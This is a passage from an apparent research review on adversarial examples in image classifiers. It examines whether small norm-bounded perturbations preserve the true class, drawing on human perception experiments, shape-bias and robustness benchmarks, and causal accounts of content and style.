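In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues also used a budget of 32/255, but they concluded that the true class had not changed. They showed 38 people ImageNet photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a series of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They computed each perturbation from ten networks, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye.

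People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the errors did not come merely from added noise. In another test, with a budget of 40/255, people had to choose between two wrong classes, such as cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane. They chose the class the attack aimed at more than half the time.

Elsayed and colleagues treat the label of the original photograph as correct and argue that people with unlimited time generally still give it. Without such a standard, an attack could not be said to fool people, because whatever they answered would be the true class. If the oracle is a panel of people with enough time to look, a wrong answer after 63 milliseconds is the viewer's error, not a change of class. The researchers did find one image of a cat, already somewhat similar to a dog, that looked more like a dog even on long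 viewing after a change of 8/255, but they did not use it in the experiment.

Gaziv and colleagues showed their pictures for longer, and the disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. This makes it less likely that their results came from people being rushed, though they did not give people unlimited time.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) also report an experiment with brief viewing. It is probably not an independent replication of the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, because it has the same budget, the same total of 38 people and the same number of people in each task. A version without a time limit is more useful here. People who had to choose between cat and dog made errors on 13.5 per cent of the attacked pictures, compared with 8.9 per cent of the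 pictures with a flipped perturbation. So even at 32/255, they gave the attacked pictures their original label more than 86 per cent of the time.

In three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, Veerabadran and colleagues used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the networks scored as more cat-like, but only a few percentage points more often than chance. This bias grew with the budget, and its 95 per cent confidence interval was 3 to 5 points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two.

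This design can detect very small effects because people have to choose even if the two pictures look almost identical. It doesn't measure whether the class has changed, since someone who finds one version of a chair slightly more cat-like still sees a chair. The result is evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same faint signals, though these signals affect people far less.

Forced choices can also exaggerate the agreement between people and networks. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between pictures. The agreement they did find seemed to come from educated guesses, based on superficial features such as colour and on the few answers available. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell nearly to chance.

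The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues had nine buttons and no option for "none of these". People had to pick an animal even if a perturbation made a dog unrecognisable, so the 90 per cent of answers that changed must include some guesses. The targeted result is stronger because guessing would produce the intended animal only 11 per cent of the time. But when the attack started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the intended animal 70 per cent of the time, even though the researchers say the pictures were often unconvincing for some classes. People's choice of the intended animal therefore does not always show that they saw it in the picture.

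### Comparing the budgets

Dividing the ℓ2 budgets by the square root of the number of colour values makes them easier to compare, because it gives the typical change to each value. For a photograph with 150,528 values, an ℓ2 size of 3 corresponds to about 2/255 per value, and a size of 30 to about 20/255. A size of 0.5 also corresponds to about 2/255 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values. The last column of the table gives a judgement of whether the original label stays correct throughout the ball.

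| Pictures and budget | Typical change per value, at most | Evidence from people | Original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3 | 2/255 | A third of the size at which targeted attacks by Gaziv and colleagues passed 10% | Probably safe, except for very small objects |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 4/255 | Largest ℓ2 size is 6.1, also below that point | Probably safe |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 2/255 | A twelfth of the size that Sharif and colleagues tested | Probably safe, but not tested directly |
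| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 8/255 | About 7% of test pictures invalid, 3% deceptive | False for a minority |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 8/255 to 16/255 | 16/255 | Slight bias in paired choices; a cat resembling a shower curtain at 16/255 | Doubtful |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 25/255 | 25/255 | Accuracy of 36% when the attack also targets people | False for many |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 30 | 20/255 | About 90% of answers changed | False for most |

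The label-preserving assumption therefore fails for a small share of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, a common budget. At the usual ImageNet budgets, the evidence supports the assumption but does not prove it. A budget too small to change what people see in a clear photograph of a dog may still be large enough to change what they see in a photograph of a cat that already looks like a dog.

The favourable evidence for ImageNet also covers only broad categories. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to tell dogs from birds, and Elsayed and colleagues merged detailed classes into broader ones because most people can't identify a Chesapeake Bay retriever. Models on the full ImageNet benchmark have to distinguish that breed from other retrievers. A perturbation too small to turn a dog into a bird might still remove the details that separate two breeds, and only people who know the breeds could judge whether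 it had.

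## Does norm-bounded training make models rely more on content?

If models make adversarial errors because they rely on style, as in the causal accounts, a model trained to withstand norm-bounded attacks should rely on style less. It should then handle a new texture or stronger light better, even if its training included neither. On the tradeoff view of Tramèr and colleagues, such a model will also miss changes of content. Both predictions could be true, because the training might weaken a model's response to every kind of change. Testing both predictions requires measuring the responses to content and to style separately, which the best-known test of shape and texture doesn't do.

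### Shape against texture

According to *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that ordinary convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, relied strongly on texture to recognise objects, whereas people rely mainly on overall shape. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures with randomised textures relied more on shape and were more robust to corruptions such as blur or noise.

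Their cue-conflict benchmark consists of 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. If a network gives the class of the shape n_s times and the class of the texture n_t times, its score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this benchmark to 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. Adversarial training increased the shape score more than methods designed to promote the use of shape did. Taken at face value, this supports the causal prediction, since the networks moved from texture towards shape, the cue that people use.

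Kim and colleagues argue that the ratio can't establish this. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The score can also rise without any gain in shape recognition. If a network recognises 20 per cent of shapes and 60 per cent of textures, its score is 0.25. If training then reduces texture recognition to 20 per cent without changing shape recognition, the score rises to 0.5.

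Cue-conflict pictures are often unclear. Kim and colleagues measured 88 people's agreement about what the pictures showed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Agreement between people was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. A network ranks all its classes for each picture, and its sensitivity to a cue is

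sensitivity = average over pictures of 1 / (rank of the correct class)

A correct class scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second place and 1/100 in hundredth place. On this test, adversarial training didn't significantly change the balance between shape and texture (p = 0.49), and it didn't raise sensitivity to either cue. Training on blended or partly masked pictures raised sensitivity to both.

The shape preference on the older benchmark is therefore weak evidence that norm-bounded training teaches a model to recognise shapes. But the new result isn't fully independent evidence against that idea. Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to affect neither cue, and when the results matched, they took this as a sign that their benchmark works. A comparison of 12 networks could also miss a small effect.

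Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary networks are biased towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the original finding, and Kim and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on their test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict benchmark. If ordinary networks use shape and texture about equally, norm-bounded training has less texture bias to correct.

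Shape and texture also don't correspond exactly to content and style. The texture of a strawberry or a brain coral helps to identify it, so a network that ignored texture would lose content. Relying more on shape doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) cites studies that link shape bias to robustness, but also one in which training on edge maps (images reduced to outlines) increased shape bias without improving robustness.

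### Blur, noise and rotation

Corruptions allow a more direct test, because they change the conditions of a picture but normally leave the object recognisable. The early results were discouraging. Tramèr and colleagues cite three 2019 studies, by Yin and colleagues, Kang and colleagues, and Tramèr and Boneh, as evidence that making a model robust to norm-bounded noise can make it less robust to other small perturbations.

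Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for medical images in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. For each of five image collections, including tissue samples, X-rays and ultrasound, they trained one network in the ordinary way and another with TRADES at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They tested both networks on the original test images and on versions with changed contrast, noise, blur, compression and other corruptions. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) for two of the collections.

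| Collection | Ordinary, unaltered | Norm-trained, unaltered | Ordinary, corrupted | Norm-trained, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The norm-trained network was less accurate on unaltered pictures in all five collections, but more accurate on corrupted ones in every collection except PneumoniaMNIST, which contains chest X-rays. A change of contrast can easily move pixels by more than 4/255, so the benefit probably extended to changes larger than those allowed in training. This is the clearest support here for the causal prediction, though the network's accuracy still fell by 30 percentage points on the corrupted tissue samples.

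The averages combine very different changes. Noise and compression scatter small errors across a picture, much like the perturbations in training, while a change of contrast alters the whole picture in a regular way. A large gain on noise could hide a small gain, or a loss, on contrast. Mouton and colleagues point out that they didn't train any network on the corruptions themselves, which might have narrowed the gap. They had no human baseline, and their corruptions were all artificial. Pictures from another hospital would differ in many ways at once, and they didn't test whether norm-bounded training helps with that kind of natural shift.

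Rotations and shifts are harder still, because even slight ones usually lie far outside the norm ball. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) examined a ResNet-50 trained at the usual ImageNet ℓ2 radius of 3. For each of 77 output units, each of which produces the logit for one class, they generated a picture that gave the unit a very high value. Then they rotated, shifted and resized these pictures.

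For comparison, they also searched for changes that each unit tolerates. The pictures they found were further from the originals than the rotated, shifted and resized ones, yet they lowered the output much less than the most extreme of those transformations did. The researchers conclude that output units aren't necessarily very robust to ordinary movements and changes of size. But a lower output doesn't always change the model's answer, and this comparison covers only the norm-trained network, so it can't show whether the training helped or hurt.

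### The same features or the same answer

The evidence about content seems contradictory, partly because the studies measure different things. The norm-trained digit classifiers kept their answers when an image was changed so that people saw a different digit, but studies of norm-trained networks find that their internal layers agree better with human vision.

A network is invariant at a layer if two pictures produce the same numbers there. Its final answer is invariant if the same class has the largest logit for both. Invariance at the logits guarantees an invariant answer, but the answer can also stay the same when the logits differ.

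Suppose a network gives the bold E logits of 9 for "E" and 2 for "F". Someone then erases the bottom bar, which turns the letter into an F, and the logits become 5 and 4. The network's logits aren't invariant, since they changed a lot when the bar was removed, but its answer is still "E", which is now wrong. A researcher would find this error by asking people for the true class, but not by looking for pictures with matching logits.

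Experiments on internal layers mostly favour norm-trained networks. The result on matching logits that Tramèr and colleagues cite comes from Engstrom and colleagues (2019). Tausani and colleagues describe a later study by Feather and colleagues (2023) that used metamers. These are artificial pictures that produce the same values in a chosen layer as a natural picture. People couldn't recognise metamers from the top layers of ordinary networks, but found those from adversarially trained networks much easier to recognise.

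These findings don't contradict the digit experiments, which concern only the final answer. Users receive only that answer, so a sensible internal layer doesn't help them, but it might make the fault easier to repair. If the logits reflect the missing bar, a better rule for turning logits into answers could use that information without changing the rest of the network.

The budgets used on digits were large enough to change the true class of many images. Tausani and colleagues' radius of 3 on photographs probably isn't, so the tradeoff argument doesn't show that errors of invariance must occur there.

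### Searching for the limits of an invariance

A metamer can be quite similar to the picture it imitates, but Tausani and colleagues looked for pictures as different as possible from the original. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, tries to keep the output for a class close to its original value while pushing the picture's representation at some earlier stage as far as possible from the original. An image generator produces pictures, and an optimisation method repeatedly improves them.

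The kind of change depended on where the researchers maximised the difference. Maximising it in the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Doing so in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and doing so in a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. The method therefore shows which changes of style a network tolerates and whether it tolerates changes that destroy the object.

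The researchers then asked 25 people to sort the pictures into 12 classes. If people still see a cup in a picture that keeps the network's "cup" output high, the network was insensitive only to changes that people would also ignore. Otherwise, it was insensitive to a change that matters to people.

People recognised pictures from the norm-trained network significantly more often than those from an ordinary one, at every stage the researchers used. The advantage was largest for differences in pixels and shrank in the deeper layers, where pictures from the norm-trained network became harder to recognise and those from the ordinary network became easier. Norm-bounded training improved agreement with people more on brightness and contrast than on changes of pose.

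This pattern may depend on the norm. When the researchers used deeper layers of an ℓ∞-trained network, the pictures remained easy to recognise or became easier. But the test used other ℓ∞-trained networks, rather than people, to recognise the pictures.

These results are evidence against the idea that norm-bounded training generally makes a model less sensitive to content, but they don't cover every kind of change. The generator was trained on natural pictures, so it favours pictures that look natural. The outputs also weren't exactly constant, since changes in pixel space lowered them by an average of 34 per cent in the test on 77 units. Because the method searches for distant pictures, it would tend to miss a nearby change such as the few strokes that turn a 3 into a 5.

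### A path from a goose to a dog

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They alter a picture of one class, such as a goose, to move it towards a picture of another, such as a Scottish terrier, while the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence.

At each step, Δ is the difference between the terrier and the current picture, and g is the slope of the loss for the answer "goose". Moving along g would change the network's confidence, so the method removes that part of Δ:

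step = η · (Δ − g · (g · Δ) / ‖g‖²)

η sets the length of the step. The remaining movement is at right angles to the slope and barely affects the confidence. A small extra step against the slope makes up for any drop in confidence, and the method stops if the confidence falls too far.

The researchers used about 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with five targets from other classes. They also measured confidence along the straight line from each starting picture to the final picture, and across triangles with the starting picture at one corner and two final pictures at the others. All confidence figures are for the starting picture's class. The norm-trained networks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches.

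| Network | LPIPS distance, final picture to target | Confidence at start | Average along lines | Average across triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, norm-trained | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, norm-trained | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

All four networks have such paths. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude from the triangles that adversarial training makes the ResNet-50 more invariant in regions far outside the norm ball used in training. The evidence for DeiT-S is mixed, because the norm-trained version has lower average confidence within the triangles but also has lower confidence at the start.

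Measured by distance to the target picture, however, norm-bounded training made the blind spots less severe for both designs. A picture that looks exactly like a terrier but is classified as "goose" is an invariance error if one starts from the goose, but an ordinary sensitivity-based adversarial example if one starts from the terrier. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final picture differs from the terrier by only about 3 in ℓ2, assuming 150,528 colour values per picture. For the norm-trained version, the difference is about 11, and the largest change to a single value averages 0.75, nearly fifty times the training budget. Traces of the original object are sometimes visible.

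The triangles are also hard to interpret. The picture at the centre of one is an equal mixture of the goose and two final pictures that resemble, say, a terrier and a meerkat. A person might see any of the three animals or none, so high confidence in "goose" isn't clearly wrong, and the ordinary network's low confidence could be another sign of excessive sensitivity. The average measures how widely a network keeps its answer, but without human labels it doesn't show how often that answer is wrong.

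A calculation in the paper illustrates how correcting one of the two faults might worsen the other. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a matrix that stretches changes in some directions more than in others, and the largest stretch is 100 times the smallest. Scaling the model so that the largest stretch is 1 makes the smallest 0.01, and the model hardly responds to changes in that direction. Scaling it so that the smallest is 1 makes the largest 100, and the model responds too strongly to changes in that direction.

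But adversarial training can change which directions a model responds to, as well as how strongly it responds overall. A weak response is also correct for some changes, such as brightening.

### The inputs that a model assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which they define as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample the manifold for the class "cat", they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the probability of "cat" passes 0.9.

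They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along separate directions, their main measure is

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, their dimension is 10² / 10 = 10. Natural CIFAR-10 pictures of one class have a dimension of about 10. Samples from an ordinary network have a dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and those from the most robust networks still have a dimension of about 250. On ImageNet, the dimension is about 20 for natural pictures and more than 130,000 for samples from an ordinary ResNet-50.

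The researchers call this gap exponential misalignment because a set's volume typically grows exponentially with its dimension. With two possible values per dimension, 10 dimensions would allow 1,024 combinations, but 250 would allow about 10⁷⁵. Across 18 networks on CIFAR-10, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions.

On this measure, norm-bounded training makes a model less invariant, because the model confidently classifies far fewer meaningless pictures as cats. In a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, some samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" are recognisable. The search began with noise and used no photographs, so their shapes must come from what the network learned. In a network with 43 per cent robust accuracy, the samples for every class still look like noise. Strong norm-bounded training therefore seems to give a network some features that people also use, though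 only for a few classes.

The change in dimension is harder to interpret. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident on CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95 per cent. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes a typical picture that a robust network gets right, so some of the difference between the sets may come from the robust networks' lower confidence.

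The estimated dimension also depends on the starting point. An ordinary network needs only a slight change to classify random noise as a cat, so its samples remain close to the original noise, which varies in every direction. The network's sensitivity then partly explains the high dimension. Salvatore and colleagues propose instead that the high dimension causes the sensitivity, because a high-dimensional set fills so much of the space that every picture lies close to it. They derive this effect in a simple geometric model, but the correlation across the 18 networks fits either explanation.

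Their results are compatible with those of Balasubramanian and colleagues, because a norm-trained network may reject noise and still classify many mixtures of geese and other animals as "goose". Neither experiment shows whether the boundary between two similar classes, such as E and F, is where people would put it.

### Faint features in medical pictures

Norm-bounded training also discourages a model from using patterns that help to predict the class but are so faint that a small perturbation can replace them. The model loses nothing essential if these patterns are style, but if some are real signs of disease, the training makes it ignore content.

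Mouton and colleagues tested whether such patterns can predict anything by themselves, using a method from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network on medical images. For each training image it classified correctly, they chose a random class and changed the pixels by at most 4/255 so that the network would predict that class. They then labelled the altered images with their new classes and trained a second network only on them.

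The altered training set should look to a specialist like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The visible anatomy no longer predicts the label, but the faint patterns do. So if the second network does better than chance on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures, it must have learned from patterns of this kind.

It did so on all five collections. Its balanced accuracy was 59 per cent on PathMNIST, where guessing would score 11, and 82 per cent on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would score 50. The patterns are therefore useful, and suppressing them may explain why the norm-trained networks lost between 2 and 12 points on unaltered pictures. But some of that loss could have other causes, since Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training often generalises poorly to new pictures.

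A pattern can help a model predict without being content. Suppose one hospital treats the sickest patients and its scanner leaves a faint trace on every picture. The trace would predict disease without having anything to do with it, like the feature x₂ in Tramèr and colleagues' artificial task.

The results on corrupted pictures aren't enough to tell whether the faint patterns are content. On four of the five collections, the networks that relied only on faint patterns fell to slightly above chance, which shows that the patterns are fragile. But blur can destroy fine detail that a pathologist needs, so a fragile pattern could still be a real sign of disease. On PneumoniaMNIST, the network that relied only on faint patterns still did well under corruption, and norm-bounded training didn't give the best result. That makes these X-rays the most promising place to look for faint content, although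 a scanner trace strong enough to survive blur would produce the same scores.

The answer also depends on who or what decides the true class. If the oracle is a panel of people looking at the picture, a pattern that none of them can see can't determine the class. But in medicine, a biopsy or the later course of an illness may show that the panel was wrong. An invisible pattern caused by the disease would then carry information about content. Two scans could lie within 4/255 of each other and look the same to every doctor, even though one came from a healthy patient and the other from a sick one. A model trained to give the same answer for every image within that distance of a scan would miss the difference.

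Mouton and colleagues don't show that any such pattern exists. Images from independent hospitals would be a better test, because a pattern left by one scanner should stop predicting disease elsewhere, while a pattern caused by the disease should still predict it. The researchers acknowledge that their study lacks this test and doesn't cover higher resolutions. They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels before training, which removed any finer signs of disease.

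## Is a norm-bounded perturbation an intervention on style?

A causal account of adversarial examples has to specify which variable in the causal graph the attacker has changed. The attacker may have changed the style, or may have altered only the finished picture and left all its causes alone, as when someone alters a patient's scan without curing the disease. If content is whatever the pixels show, the attacker may even have changed the content, as when erasing the bottom bar of a handwritten E turns it into an F.

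### Attacks that leave the set of natural pictures

If an attacker has changed only the style, the same content must be able to produce the altered picture under some other style s′:

x + δ = g(c, s′)

Zhang and colleagues take this view in their paper on deep CAMA, where they call recent attacks a type of intervention on M, the causes that someone can manipulate. Brightening the bold E by 0.02 meets the condition, but adding the pattern of ±0.03 doesn't if brightness is the only style variable. When the pattern has as many pluses as minuses, the squared distance between the attacked picture and an E brightened by b is 9 + 10,000b², which is smallest at b = 0. So no brightened E is closer to the attacked picture than the original, which is 3 away, the full size of the pattern.

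Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made this kind of comparison for real attacks. They rendered the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and gave each letter a random position, size, slant and rotation. The pictures that the renderer can produce form what they call the manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than a picture has pixels. They trained networks on these letters and attacked them with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. For each of 4,377 successful attacks, they searched for the nearest picture on the manifold with the same letter and font.

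That nearest picture was almost always the original, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. The result was the same for 3,837 attacks on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, although the manifold there was approximated from each picture's 50 nearest neighbours.

Almost any perturbation unrelated to style would behave this way. Position, size, slant and rotation are controlled by six settings, which can move a picture in only six independent directions. Because the picture has 784 pixels, a random perturbation would on average have less than 1 per cent of its squared length in those six directions.

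The measurement also can't distinguish a meaningless pattern from a change of content. Erasing the bottom bar of the bold E turns it into an F and is a change of size 9. The nearest E that differs from the original only in brightness is 8.95 away from that F, so this change is also nearly perpendicular to changes in brightness. The experiment is good evidence that typical attacks on these letters weren't changes of style, but it can't show that the attacks preserved the class.

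### Attacks that stay among the natural pictures

Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors on the manifold. They described each picture by a short list of numbers z, from which a decoder dec renders the picture, and looked for a small change ζ to that list:

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y)

On the rendered letters, these attacks are full interventions on style because they move, turn or resize a letter. The researchers found them much harder to produce than ordinary attacks. For EMNIST and pictures of clothing, the researchers had to learn the decoder from data, and the attacks removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

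Their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example requires the original class to remain the most probable one. They try to ensure this by training a separate decoder for each class. But learned decoders are imperfect, and one of the attacked As came out irregular. Removing part of a stroke can also turn an E into an F, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the decoders. Because the definition relies on probabilities under the data distribution, it doesn't cover pictures that the distribution never produces, and a panel of people is still needed to judge those.

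Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. With more training pictures, the test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, so they treated these attacks as ordinary failures to generalise. The success rate of norm-bounded attacks hardly changed, except for adversarially trained networks. Learning to handle new positions and rotations therefore did little to protect the other networks against pixel patterns.

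Combining norm-bounded and on-manifold adversarial training improved accuracy on new pictures but reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks. If both kinds of attack exploited the same fault, we would expect training against one to help against the other.

### What counts as a natural picture

Whether an attack leaves the manifold depends on how one defines the manifold. *OMG-ATTACK* (2023) defines a class's manifold as every image that a perfect classifier would assign to the class. By this definition, every attacked picture whose true class is unchanged is still on the manifold, including an E with the ±0.03 pattern, which everyone reads as an E. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) uses a manifold that contains an object's picture and its natural variations, such as rotations. This definition is much closer to the condition x + δ = g(c, s′).

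*Attribute-Guided Encryption with Facial Texture Masking* (2023) classifies attacks computed on pixels as off-manifold. It reports that on-manifold attacks have broken adversarially trained models and describes a threat model that combines both kinds of perturbation. This combination would be unnecessary if norm balls already covered the relevant style changes.

The evidence from rendered letters may not carry over to photographs. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* describes the view that natural data contain faint pixel correlations that people can't see and that adversarial training suppresses. If so, an attack on a photograph might add a pattern that some natural photographs also contain. Stutz and colleagues' renderer adds no such patterns to its letters. They also tested photographs of faces, but their decoders were poor at faces and most of the on-manifold attacks looked unrealistic.

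Salvatore and colleagues provide indirect evidence about photographs by measuring how far an input has to move before a model confidently classifies it as a truck. Natural images of other classes had to move only slightly less far than random noise, and the two distances correlated strongly across models. If the shortest path to "truck" consisted of realistic changes to a scene, one would expect a larger difference between photographs and noise.

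One could still call every perturbation a change of style by counting noise in each pixel as style. Zhang and colleagues do list noise among the manipulations that deep CAMA's M may represent. The renderer then becomes

x = g(c, s) + n

where n holds one number per pixel. Every δ is now an intervention on n, but so is erasing the bar of the E. A picture of an F could come from an F without noise or from an E with a lot of noise, so the picture no longer determines its content, as von Kügelgen and colleagues require. Limiting the size of n restores this if the limit is less than half the distance between the classes. But this brings back a norm and a budget, which the causal definition of an attack was supposed to make unnecessary.

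### Separate groups and overlapping balls

If every picture has exactly one content, we can group all pictures by content. A change of style keeps a picture in its group, so any number of such changes does too. For example, brightening the bold E by 0.2 in seven steps of at most 0.03 each still gives an E.

Closeness in a norm doesn't sort pictures into groups, because a picture can lie within ε of a second one, and the second within ε of a third, while the first and third are more than ε apart. For example, an attacker can turn the bold E into an F by fading its bottom bar from 0.95 to 0.05 in 30 steps of 0.03. Each picture lies in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03 around the previous one. If every step changed only the style, the F would have the same content as the E, so at least one step must have changed the content. Yet 0.03 is about the usual bound for small colour photographs.

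The same argument applies to any budget ε above zero, because the straight line between two pictures at distance D can be divided into D/ε steps, rounded up. So if there are at least two classes, no such budget makes every perturbation of every picture a change of style. A classifier whose answer never changed within distance ε of any possible picture would give all pictures the same answer, like the constant classifier Jacobsen and colleagues described.

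People may see neither an E nor an F somewhere along the chain, but a step that makes a readable letter unreadable isn't purely a change of style either. A stronger objection to the chain argument is that researchers test robustness around the pictures in a dataset, which rarely include half-faded letters. The bold E and the bold F are 0.9 apart in ℓ∞, so balls of radius 0.03 around them don't meet, and a small budget can be safe for clear pictures. The chain argument only rules out defining a change of style by its size alone.

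### A label that cannot change

In the causal graph of *CausalAdv*, the attacker adds δ to the finished picture, and the label Y stays the same however large δ is. *CausalAdv* doesn't require the attacked picture to come from any style.

For example, the oracle's class in the artificial task by Tramèr and colleagues is the sign of x₁. Suppose x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, so the label is +1. An attacker subtracts 0.99 from both, leaving x₁ = −0.49 and x₂ = 0.01. The oracle now assigns class −1, while Y in the graph is still +1.

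| Classifier | Answer after the attack | Scored against Y | Scored against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x₁ | −1 | Wrong | Right |
| Uses x₂ | +1 | Right | Wrong |

Zhang and colleagues' training loss in *CausalAdv* also compares the classifier's answer on X + δ with Y. Suppose a classifier correctly gives the attacked input a probability of 0.9 of belonging to class −1. Its loss against Y is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, while its loss against the oracle's answer would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. Training reduces the loss against Y and so moves the classifier towards the wrong answer.

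The *CausalAdv* graph has only this one label, so no perturbation can change the true class in it. The graph therefore rules out invariance-based adversarial examples, even where people would see them. This follows from the published graph and loss, but Zhang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion themselves.

A second label would make these errors expressible. If O is the oracle and X̃ the attacked picture, one can add

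Ỹ = O(X̃)

with an arrow from X̃ to Ỹ. When the model's answer changes but Ỹ = Y, the error is one of sensitivity. When the answer stays at Y but Ỹ is another class, the error is one of invariance. The difficulty is that training would need Ỹ for every attacked picture, and people would have to supply it.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that X and X̃ have the same support, meaning that the same pictures are possible with and without an attack. They assume this because perturbations are usually bounded, but a bounded change can still produce a picture that never occurs naturally. In the artificial task, x₁ is always 0.5 or −0.5 before the attack, so an attack that changes it to −0.49 produces a new value. The attacks on rendered letters also produced pictures outside the natural set. The natural data contain no association between style and label for such pictures, so the attacked distribution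 has no natural association to match.

### When the old label is right

Whether a label should stay fixed depends on what it refers to. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen point out that if a person classifies an existing picture, the picture is a cause of the label. If the label refers to the real object, as when researchers ask people to photograph certain objects, the label is a cause of the picture.

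Suppose an attacker edits a healthy patient's scan so that every doctor sees a tumour. If the label is the patient's condition, it is still "healthy", and the *CausalAdv* graph correctly leaves it unchanged. A model that answers "healthy" would also be correct, though it would need some evidence of the edit to distinguish this scan from one showing a real tumour. If the label is what the scan shows, it is now "tumour", and answering "healthy" is an invariance error.

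*CausalAdv* combines the two meanings. In its graph, the label comes before the picture, as if the label referred to the object. But its argument that attacks leave content unchanged relies on how people react to the finished picture, and imperceptible changes don't affect those reactions. The two meanings give the same answer as long as people still see the original object.

### Content as a function of the picture

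Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define content by what a picture makes someone do. They start from a behaviour T, such as a person answering that a picture contains a 7. Two pictures i and j belong to the same causal class if they have the same effect on that behaviour:

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

The operation man(I = i) means changing the pixels to those of i and leaving everything else alone, including the hidden circumstances that produced the original picture. The visual cause C is the function that assigns each picture its causal class. The researchers stress that pixels constitute a picture's features, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. Changing the pixels can therefore change the content directly.

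In their example, one hidden coin toss puts a vertical bar in the picture and separately makes the behaviour more likely. Another toss puts in a horizontal bar, and seeing that bar makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour, but only drawing or erasing the horizontal one changes it, so the vertical bar is a spurious correlate, S.

An intervention on C alters the picture in a way that changes C but not S, and an intervention on S does the reverse. If the behaviour is the letter that people read, erasing the bar of the E changes C, however small the erasure is. The ±0.03 pattern does not change C. Unless it happens to predict people's answers, it does not change S either, so it is not an intervention on either variable. S is narrower than style, since lighting unrelated to the behaviour belongs to neither C nor S.

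The definition also depends on whose behaviour T is. Chalupka and colleagues intend it for animals, neurons and robots as well as people. If T is a network's answer, every perturbation that changes the answer also changes the visual cause of that answer. The claim that an attack leaves content unchanged therefore only makes sense if people, or some other oracle, are the judge of content.

### Searching for the nearest picture of another class

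Chalupka and colleagues then define a manipulator, which changes a picture's causal class with as small a change as possible:

M_C(i, k) = the picture in causal class k that lies nearest to i

The class-change distance ε*(i) is the ℓ2 distance from picture i to the nearest readable picture of any other class. The manipulator looks for this nearest picture because its distance from i limits how large a safe budget can be.

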